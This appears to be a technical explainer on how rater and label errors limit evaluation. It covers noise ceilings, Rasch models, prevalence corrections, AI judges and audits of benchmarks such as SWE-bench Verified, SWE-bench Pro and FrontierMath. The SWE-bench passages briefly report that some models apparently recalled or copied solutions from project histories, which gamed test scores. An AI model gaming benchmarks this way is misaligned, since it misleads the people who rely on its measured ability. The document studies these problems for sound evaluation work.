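Suppose we know from gold items that C catches at least 70% of flaws and wrongly flags at most 15% of sound answers. C flags 24% of the answers, so the flawed share is between 11% and 34%. If B catches at least 50% of flaws, B's flag rate of 16% lowers the upper limit to 32%. These limits hold in both the base case and the shared-miss case because they don't depend on how the raters' mistakes are related. They assume that the raters are as accurate on ordinary items as the gold items suggest.

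A project can also have an expert check how often the raters are right when they agree. In the shared-miss case, A and B both flag 114 of the 1,000 answers and both accept 734. Suppose the expert checks random samples from each group and concludes that at least 90% of the answers both flag are flawed and at least 90% of those both accept are sound. The share of all answers that are flawed is then at least 0.9 × 11.4% = 10% and at most 1 − 0.9 × 73.4% = 34%.

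Chen and colleagues advise recording which judges flagged an item, not only how many. In the shared-miss case, an answer flagged only by C has a 37% chance of being flawed, compared with 8% for one flagged only by A. A project that stored only the number of flags would treat these answers alike. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to three language models that labelled toxic text, calibrating each model separately instead of using the count roughly halved the width of the estimated range for the share of flawed items.

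### Rasch models for graded scores

Raters often give a score, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instead of accepting or flagging an answer. One rater may score everything lower than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order. Rasch models measure this difference in severity.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version called the many-facet Rasch model on ratings of hate speech. The data cover 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, for instance whether a comment was disrespectful or called for violence. For each pair of neighbouring response options, the model is

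log odds of the higher option = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that option

A severe rater here demands more before calling a comment hateful. Suppose a rater with severity 0 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring options for some comment. A rater with severity 1 would choose the more hateful of the two only 27% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. Because different people rated different comments, the model can adjust each comment's score for how severe its raters were.

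The model can estimate each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, because adding one point to every comment's hatefulness and one point to every rater's severity would leave all the predicted ratings unchanged. If the entire panel misses a coded insult, the model gives comments containing it lower scores, and no rater appears too lenient. The same would happen if a panel judging AI answers missed a common kind of false claim.

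One remedy is to set the scale with a different group of raters. Sachdeva and Boudol held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models on that scale. This measures how the models compare with people, not whether the people were right. For hate speech, there may not always be a single right answer.

When the researchers instead built the scale from the language models' ratings alone, it ranked the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.92). But the models set a much higher bar than people for the most serious questions, such as whether a comment called for violence or genocide. They also used the answer options for those questions erratically, with thresholds out of order, even though their agreement on the violence question was fairly high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76).

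Severity also doesn't measure how well a rater distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Rater A flags 22% of the answers, and someone who judged the same answers and flagged 22% of them at random would get the same severity. Statistics on how well each rater's scores fit the model can reveal the random rater, whose flags would be unrelated to everyone else's. They are much less likely to reveal a mistake that most of the panel shares.

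## How rater error limits what a dataset can measure

Projects often reuse their raters' verdicts as an answer key for testing other systems. Suppose the project in the running example scores automatic checkers (programs that accept or flag answers as a rater would) by how often they match rater A. A perfect checker would be right about all 1,000 answers, but A is wrong about 140 of them, so the checker would match A on only 860 and score 86%. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score we could expect a perfect system to reach against imperfect labels.

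### Calculating the ceiling

When every item has one right verdict, a perfect system matches a label exactly when the label is right. The ceiling is therefore the accuracy of the labels:

noise ceiling = 1 − (flawed share × labels' miss rate + sound share × labels' false-alarm rate)

Combining raters raises the ceiling. In the base case, the majority vote of A, B and C misses 21.2% of flaws and wrongly flags 1.9% of sound answers, so the ceiling is 1 − (0.2 × 0.212 + 0.8 × 0.019) = 94.2%.

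| Labels | Ceiling, base case | Ceiling, shared-miss case |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 86% | 86% |
| B alone | 88% | 88% |
| C alone | 88% | 88% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 94.2% | 92.7% |

A ceiling is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. In the shared-miss case, the latent class model in the previous section estimated that 14% of the answers are flawed and that A misses 6% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. Using those estimates, a project would set the ceiling for A's labels at 91% instead of 86%, and might keep trying to improve a checker that was already perfect.

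A score near the ceiling doesn't show that a system is nearly perfect. A checker that scores 85% against A's labels disagrees with A on 15% of answers. If those include all of the 14% that A got wrong, the checker is wrong on only 1% of answers. If they include none of them, the checker has repeated all of A's mistakes and is wrong on 29%.

### Smaller gaps between systems

Label errors also make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose a random fraction r of the labels on yes/no items are wrong. A checker with accuracy a matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

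score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r = r + a × (1 − 2r)

Subtracting one checker's score from another's gives

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2r)

If 14% of the labels are wrong, the measured gap between two checkers is the true gap multiplied by 0.72. Checkers that are right on 95% and 90% of answers would score 82.4% and 78.8%, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 5. The project would need about 1 / 0.72² = 1.9 times as many items to detect the smaller gap as reliably, because the chance variation in the comparison stays about the same.

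This formula assumes that wrong labels are equally common among flawed and sound answers. A's aren't. A mislabels 30% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, so differences between checkers shrink by a factor of 0.4 on flawed answers and only 0.8 on sound ones. That can reverse the order of two checkers, even if their mistakes have nothing to do with A's:

| Checker | Flaws caught | Sound answers accepted | True accuracy | Score against A's labels |
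|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 90% | 91.0% | 79.2% |
| Y | 70% | 95% | 90.0% | 80.4% |

X is better because it catches many more flaws, but it gets little credit for that when scored against A's labels. Testing on more answers would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

Gaps shrink less when the answers are open-ended, such as a number or a formula, than when they are yes/no. A wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key, so the score is roughly a × (1 − r) and gaps are multiplied by about 1 − r. Multiple-choice questions usually fall in between, although a tempting wrong option can bring them close to the yes/no case.

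### Agreement between annotators is not the ceiling

A system can agree with an annotator more often than a second annotator does. Many researchers nevertheless treat the agreement between two annotators as the highest score a system could reach, instead of estimating their labels' error rate. In the base case, A and B agree on 79.6% of answers, but a perfect checker matches A on 86% and B on 88%, because its disagreements with A come only from A's mistakes, while B's disagreements with A come from the mistakes of both. An imperfect checker that was right on 95% of flawed answers and 95% of sound ones, and made mistakes independently of A and B, would still match A on 82.4% and B on 84.2%.

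Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can score higher against annotators than they score against each other. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number, and the higher it was, the more likely an annotator was to label the item positive. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model trained on the training labels and then labelled the test items. Over 100 runs, the model's F1 score against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' score against each other averaged 0.58. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positives found with the share of positive labels that are right.) The annotators' random variation largely cancels out over 1,000 training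 labels, so the model can learn which label is more likely for each item, and it always gives that label.

The researchers then made the simulation more realistic by varying how consistent the annotators were, how far their thresholds for a positive label differed, and how much they relied on a second feature that the model couldn't see. In 26 of 27 settings, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. When the annotators' thresholds differed, the model learned a compromise threshold, which was closer to each of theirs than theirs were to each other. The model fell short only when the annotators were very consistent, had the same threshold, and gave the hidden feature half as much weight as the visible one. When the researchers made the model's answers as random as the annotators', its agreement was still higher in 20 settings.

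These simulations are simple, but real systems have also beaten annotator agreement. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, who found 20 such systems in six papers, on tasks from picking out terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. Neither they nor a professional search service found any evidence that agreement sets a ceiling on performance. Believing in that ceiling can lead to wasted work. Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999, a new word-similarity dataset, partly because systems had reached the agreement level on older datasets, but those datasets might still have been able to distinguish better systems from worse ones.

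Agreement can also be higher than the ceiling. Two raters who make exactly the same mistakes agree on everything, but a perfect system would still lose points wherever they are wrong. On yes/no items, agreement exceeds the average ceiling when both raters are wrong together on more than half as many items as the average rater gets wrong. A and B are wrong on 13% of answers on average, so they would have to be wrong together on more than 6.5%. In the shared-miss case they are both wrong on 5.4%, so their agreement of 84.8% is a little below the average ceiling of 87%.

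### Scoring above the ceiling

A system that makes the same mistakes as the raters can beat a perfect one. Take a checker that is right about everything except the 50 flaws that A and B both overlook in the shared-miss case. It is 95% accurate, and a perfect checker is 100% accurate, but their scores are in the opposite order:

| Labels, shared-miss case | Perfect checker | Checker that misses the 50 shared flaws |
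|---|---|---|
| A alone | 86% | 91% |
| B alone | 88% | 93% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 92.7% | 97.7% |

A system can learn such mistakes by training on the same raters' labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a case of this in TRUE, a collection of datasets whose labels mark whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They had a group of language models relabel 160 random examples from each of four datasets. Whenever the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label.

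They found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, or about 13% overall. A perfect system would therefore have scored about 87% on the original labels. The accuracy of several real ones was:

| System | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% |
| DeBERTa-v3, first trained on a related task | 87% | 87% |

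The two DeBERTa models had trained on other examples from the same datasets. On the original labels, the better one scored as high as a perfect system would, although it was wrong on 13% of the corrected labels. The plain version fell from second to eighth out of nine models on a different measure, ROC AUC.

The size of these changes shows roughly how each system did on the mislabeled examples. GPT-4 gave the corrected answer on nearly nine in ten of them, the better DeBERTa model on half, and the plain one on about four in ten. The DeBERTa models may have learned the original annotators' habits, or the examples may have been hard for both people and small models.

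The comparison favours the large language models, because the researchers checked only labels that differed from the answers of GPT-4 and another large model, PaLM 2. If both models gave the same wrong answer as the label, the label stayed in the answer key and counted against any DeBERTa model that got the example right. But this can't explain why the plain model so often matched wrong labels.

The result matters for Xu and colleagues' argument that some models beat the average annotator. They treat a model's score against the annotators' combined labels as a minimum for its true accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the best model scored 91.9%, while they calculated that the average annotator was right at most 90.4% of the time. On a two-way sentiment task, the figures were 97.1% and 96.0%. But if the corrected TRUE labels are right, the plain DeBERTa model violates the second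 assumption of their argument, described earlier, because it repeated wrong labels more often than it corrected them.

### Audits of AI benchmarks

Human error also affects automatic scoring, because people write or choose the answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark. However, *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors.

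OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) suggests a higher rate. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Because the auditors chose problems that a model often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so the overall rate is at least that high.

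If correct solutions always failed on those 82 problems, the highest score a model could get with correct solutions would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so there was little room for real improvement. A score above 83.6% could mean that a model had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it. A model that solved those 31 problems and the 418 without a known flaw would score about 90%.

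An audit of failed solutions reveals tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined solutions that passed. Four maintainers, the people who decide which code goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions from three of the benchmark's projects without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

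METR's adjustment uses a measured noise ceiling. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR divides every model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. With only 47 solutions, the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the same model between 43% and 63%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its intervals. Dividing also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad solution. If they approved 10% of the bad ones, the adjusted score would be (34 − 10) / (68 − 10) = 41%. Some of their rejections of the 47 solutions may also have been correct, since a project's standards can change after it accepts code.

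In February 2026, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five per task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they couldn't find flaws in tasks the filter had missed.

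If 30% of the tasks always failed correct solutions, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, which led the ranking site Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

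Lenient tests may be more common than those figures suggest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from an AI model and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one.

Strict and lenient tests both make it harder to tell systems apart. If a share s of the tasks fail every solution and a share l pass every solution, then

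score = l + (1 − s − l) × share of the other tasks solved

If raters reject 20% of correct answers (s) and accept 10% of wrong ones (l), a perfect system scores 80% and one that can't solve anything scores 10%. The difference between any two systems' scores shrinks by 30%.

Checking a random sample doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the error rate if the checkers can't find the errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the set and reported that mathematicians had given a random sample of the problems a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers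 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

The 2024 and 2026 figures may not cover the same problems, since the benchmark grew in between, and some of the 2026 corrections may have been minor. But most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the problems, which can take a specialist days to solve. A reviewer who reads through a solution can easily miss the same error its author missed.

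A guess has less than a 1% chance of being right on FrontierMath problems, so a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key. If a third of the keys were wrong, a perfect system would score about 67%. A model that solved 3% of the problems would have lost about one point to the same errors, so they mattered little when the benchmark was new and more as models improved. Backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

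Model rankings also stayed largely the same in a later audit of image datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people mark every visible object in four datasets used to test object detectors. They found 40% more objects than the original labels in one dataset, COCO, and 60% more in another, KITTI. Finding an unlabelled object can count as a false alarm, so a perfect detector would lose points. Many of the missing objects are small, or sit in groups or regions that the original labels deliberately skipped. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that raters clearly recognised, the missing ones in COCO came to 7.3% of the original number. Rankings presumably changed little because missing labels affect most detectors in similar ways. The order did change on TRUE, because some models were much more likely than others to match the wrong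 labels.

### Graded scores

When raters give scores, such as 1 to 10 for helpfulness, researchers usually report the correlation between a system's scores and the raters' average. Random variation in the ratings limits this correlation too. Suppose each average rating is a true score plus independent noise. As with the airport screeners' scores, reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the true scores, and

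measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A perfect system has a true correlation of 1, so its expected correlation with the ratings is at most the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the system's own scores are also noisy, the expected correlation is further multiplied by the square root of their reliability. Psychologists call this reduction in correlation "attenuation."

A project can estimate the reliability by splitting its raters into halves:

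1. For each answer, divide the raters at random into two equal groups and average the scores within each group.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages over all the answers.
3. Repeat with many random splits and take the mean correlation, h.
4. Use the Spearman–Brown formula to convert this from half the raters to all of them: reliability = 2h / (1 + h).

If ten people rate each answer and h is 0.60, the reliability is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 and the ceiling is √0.75 = 0.87. Treating 0.60 itself as the ceiling would repeat the mistake of using annotator agreement. The same formula shows how the ceiling depends on the number of raters:

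| Raters per answer | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With one rater per answer, two systems whose true correlations are 0.90 and 0.80 would appear to have 0.43 and 0.38.

Comparing two halves of the raters can't reveal errors that all of them share. If every rater gives longer answers an extra point, the calculation counts that point as part of the true score because it appears in both halves. The result is a ceiling on how well a system can predict the average score from such raters, and a system that scored answers correctly would fall short of it.

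### Ceilings for human preferences

Preference data can limit the score a system can get even if no rater ever makes a mistake. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer the first of two chatbot answers. A system does best by predicting the more popular answer, which matches a randomly chosen person's choice with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If people split 90/10 on half of the pairs and 60/40 on the rest, the highest expected score against single votes is 75%, so a system with that score may already be predicting the more popular answer every time.

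Two random people agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 67% here, so agreement is again below the ceiling. In general, if the agreement rate is G and there are only two options,

G ≤ ceiling ≤ [1 + √(2G − 1)] / 2

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, the best possible system for predicting one expert's choices would therefore be right between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the comparisons.

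Collecting more votes per pair raises the ceiling. In the example, using the majority vote of five people as the label would raise it from 75% to 84%. Five votes would not raise it further because a 60/40 pair would still be labeled with the less popular answer about a third of the time. The majority label also doesn't show that people are split 60/40 on such a pair. A project studying what users like could have systems predict the split instead.

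A system that knows who is choosing can exceed the ceiling for a random person, up to a limit set by that person's own consistency. In the study described earlier, ten people repeated 75 choices after three days and stayed on the same side 68% of the time. By the same formula, even a system tailored to them could match at most 68% to 80% of their choices, though the sample is very small and some of them may have changed their minds.

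These ceilings limit how well a system can predict raters' choices, but developers often use those choices to measure quality. Suppose raters pick the longer answer over the more accurate one in 10% of pairs. A system that always picked the more accurate answer would be marked wrong on those pairs, while one that had learned the raters' preference for length would get credit for them.

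## Correcting results with the estimated error rates

A project that knows a rater's error rates can work backwards from the rater's verdicts to the share of answers that are really flawed. Rater A's flags fall on flawed answers that A caught and on sound answers that A wrongly flagged:

flag rate = flawed share × hit rate + sound share × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. Solving for the flawed share gives

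flawed share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For A, it gives (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the correct share. B flags 16% of the answers and C flags 24%, but their corrected shares are also 20%. The results are the same in the shared-miss case, because the formula uses only one rater's verdicts and error rates at a time. The formula estimates only the overall share of flawed answers, so the project still doesn't know which of the answers that A accepted are flawed.

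Comparing two models is simpler, because the false-alarm rate cancels out. In the first section, A's ratings showed a model improving from 60% to 78% when it had really improved from 50% to 80%. Dividing the 18-point gain by A's separation (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, 0.60) gives the true gain of 30 points. If the separation is zero, as it is for a rater who flags answers at random, no formula can recover the flawed share from the flags.

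### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Projects normally estimate the error rates from a limited number of gold items. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected share in that case:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + P² × H(1 − H)/m + (1 − P)² × F(1 − F)/r] / (H − F)²

Here q is the flag rate over n answers, P is the corrected flawed share, H is the hit rate on m flawed gold items, and F is the false-alarm rate on r sound ones. The three terms are the chance variation in q, H and F, and dividing by the squared separation magnifies all of them. A's separation of 0.60 makes every margin of error 1.7 times as wide, and a separation of 0.20 would make them five times as wide.

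Experts have to label the gold items, and they could instead spend that time checking a random sample of the answers. The table compares the two uses of their labels, assuming that half of the gold items are flawed:

| Expert labels | Margin if they serve as gold items to correct A's 1,000 verdicts | Margin if experts check random answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±14 points | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±7 points | ±4 points |

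Even if the project knew A's error rates exactly, the margin on the corrected share would be about 4 points. The direct check is more precise here and ignores A's verdicts altogether. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the general comparison for AI judges. If the judge assesses an unlimited number of answers and the gold items contain the best mix of flawed and sound ones, then

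labels for a direct check / labels for the correction = P(1 − P) × (H − F)² / [P√(H(1 − H)) + (1 − P)√(F(1 − F))]²

The correction saves labels only if this ratio is above 1. It is 0.52 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.77 for C, so a direct check needs fewer labels than correcting any of the three raters' results. For a rater who misses 10% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, the ratio is about 4. The formula doesn't account for reusing gold items on later batches, which a project can do as long as the error rates stay the same.

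When flaws are rare, a few false alarms in the validation study can greatly change the corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no false alarms and about −1% with two.

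Corrected rates can also fall below zero in AI evaluation. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* describes a correction for an AI judge that checked whether recommended films were in a catalogue. The 2026 study estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. A result below 0% or above 100% can come from chance, but it can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the items being judged.

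*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises surveys that treat a test's error rates as exactly known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in the rates, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. One alternative is to resample both the gold items and the ordinary verdicts many times and repeat the correction each time. But if the gold set contains no false alarms, no resample will contain any either. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the error rates from a probability distribution that allows for a true rate above zero even when the observed rate is zero. With 48 calibration items for each of two conditions, its interval for the corrected difference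 between them included zero.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction fails mainly when the error rates on the gold items differ from those on the actual work, and none of these intervals accounts for that. Suppose the project's gold items contain only obvious flaws and A catches 90% of them. The corrected share is then (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 15%. The true share is 20%, so the corrected estimate is further off than A's uncorrected 22%.

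The next table shows what the project would conclude from A's 22% flag rate with other error rates:

| Hit rate on gold items | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| 70% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| 90% | 20% | 15% | 9% |

An error of five points in the false-alarm rate can distort the estimate more than an error of 20 points in the hit rate. Here the true share of flawed answers is 20%. Overstating the false-alarm rate by five points gives an estimate of 13%, and overstating the hit rate by 20 points gives 15%. The false-alarm rate has more effect because it applies to the sound answers, which outnumber the flawed ones four to one. Projects that put most of their effort into collecting flawed answers as gold items may be neglecting the rate that matters more.

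Error rates can also go out of date when the model changes. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF raised the share of wrong programs that students accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%. Suppose raters miss flawed answers at these rates, 20% of the model's answers are flawed before and after RLHF, and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The raters will flag 22% of answers before RLHF and 18% after. Correcting the 18% with the old error rates would suggest that only 14% of answers are flawed, although the model hasn't improved. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analyses the same problem for AI judges. It adds that correcting with error rates estimated on an earlier model gives noisier results than not correcting, even if the rates haven't changed.

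Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied how error rates vary with the material when AI judges decide whether an AI agent has succeeded at a task with many steps. They cite an analysis in which three judges recognised 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records but only 18–48% in the longest third. Different agents produce records of different lengths, so one pair of error rates can't be right for all of them.

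They derive the resulting error exactly. In terms of flawed answers, it is

error in corrected share = [P × (H − H₀) + (1 − P) × (F − F₀)] / (H₀ − F₀)

where P, H and F are the true values for the answers in question, and H₀ and F₀ are the rates from the gold items. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so chance in the gold items played no part. The corrected success rates were still wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and the correction didn't put the four agents in the right order in any of 250 runs. When people checked a random sample of each agent's work instead, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. Since the judge's errors were simulated, these numbers show how badly the correction can fail, not how badly it usually does.

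Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of material only partly solves the problem, because it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided the records into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, they could estimate the error rates only for kinds that together made up 21% of the records. With 4,800 labels this share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people checked a random 12% of the records.

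A project can also overcorrect its results by applying overall error rates to an easy part of its data. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports this for AI judges and notes that collecting more data would not fix it.

### An audit corrected for its annotator's misses

Benchmark makers often keep the items that current models get wrong, so that the test stays hard. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows that this also favours mislabelled items. When people relabelled ImageNet's validation images, they found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong.

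Guo then audited two benchmarks built in this way, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. One volunteer judged whether the label fitted the image, for 200 images from each, without seeing any model's answer. The ImageNet-Hard images came from sources that nobody had independently relabelled, mostly sketches and a collection of photographs called ObjectNet. Guo mixed in 30 controls, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones, whose status two earlier relabellings agreed on. The annotator gave a verdict on 29 of them, missing 4 of 14 wrong labels (29%) and flagging none of the 15 correct ones. With a false-alarm rate of zero, the correction only requires dividing by the hit rate:

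| Images | Labels the annotator judged wrong | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 14% | 7% to 25% |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 57% | 40% to 90% |

The corrections rest on only 14 controls. Raters missed 4 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 12% to 55% for the miss rate. One more miss would have raised the corrected figure from 57% to 64%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 52%. Guo reports the 57% as a follow-up analysis next to the uncorrected 41%, which seems right with so little evidence for the correction.

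The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain, and it matters more for ImageNet-A. An annotator who wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels would still have a 21% chance of making no mistakes on 15 controls. At that rate, the corrected share would be zero for ImageNet-A and about 50% for ImageNet-Hard. The interval of 7% to 25% probably excludes this possibility, because Guo calculates intervals by resampling.

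The controls may also have been easier than the audited images, since both relabellings agreed on them and the benchmarks contain images that models find hard. In that case, the annotator missed more than 29% of the wrong labels in the benchmarks. The annotator judged 66% of the ObjectNet labels wrong, which the correction raises to 92%. The miss rate on ObjectNet could not have been above 34%, because the corrected share would then exceed 100%. Even the 66% may be too high, because ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer placed in front of the camera, and an annotator may reject a correct label when the object is unrecognisable.

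Unclear images add more uncertainty than the correction does for ImageNet-A. The annotator marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear, and the 10% figure excludes them. That figure would be 7% if all 60 were correctly labelled and 37% if all were mislabelled. Guo also showed the annotator 20 images twice. The annotator reached a verdict both times on 12 of them, and the two verdicts always matched, even though the annotator missed more than a quarter of the wrong labels among the controls.

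Guo's results with two AI judges show that error rates measured on one set of images may not hold on another. For about 300 of the ImageNet-Hard images, human relabelling had shown that 32.4% of the labels were wrong. Guo corrected the judges' verdicts on these images with error rates measured on three other sets of ImageNet images, and got estimates of 32.4%, 5.8% and 14.1%. On ImageNet-A, the corrected estimates were between 0% and 3%, because the judges caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found. A project that had measured the judges' error rates on only one set of images could not have known whether its corrected estimate was accurate.

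### A few careful labels and many cheap verdicts

A random sample of expert labels avoids the transfer problem, because the experts judge the same material that the project wants to know about. Cheap verdicts can then make the estimate more precise. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes for automatic evaluation. In the terms used here,

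estimated flawed share = expert's flawed share in the sample + λ × (AI judge's flag rate on the other answers − AI judge's flag rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI judge with the same error rates as rater A judges 10,200 answers, and an expert checks a random sample of 200. The expert finds that 43 (21.5%) are flawed. The judge flags 24% of the sample but 22% of the other 10,000 answers, which suggests that the sample by chance contains slightly too many flawed answers. The weight λ determines how far to adjust for this. With λ = 0.56, the best value for such a judge, the estimated share of flawed answers is 21.5 + 0.56 × (22 − 24) = 20.4%.

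For any fixed λ, this estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the same bias appears in both flag rates and cancels out. An inaccurate judge only makes the method less useful. Here the margin of error falls from 5.5 points to 4.5, so the 200 expert labels give about as much precision as 300 would without the judge.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels such a design needs. If n\* labels would be enough without the AI judge, and ρ is the correlation between human ratings and the values predicted from the judge's ratings, then no number of AI verdicts can reduce the requirement below

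n\* × (1 − ρ²)

With ρ² = 0.7, 65 human labels and 2,000 AI verdicts are as informative as 200 human labels. Matching 200 human labels takes at least 60, however many AI verdicts are added. For a judge with A's error rates, ρ² is only about 0.34, so the minimum would be 133. Researchers also have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if they overestimate it, they will collect too few human labels.

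Choi and colleagues tested on real judges whether correcting verdicts saves human labels. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a judged model. Correcting the judge's verdicts needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. This was despite assumptions that favoured correction, namely unlimited free verdicts and the best mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the error rates.

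A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of how many labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% accuracy and about a third fewer labels than a direct check.

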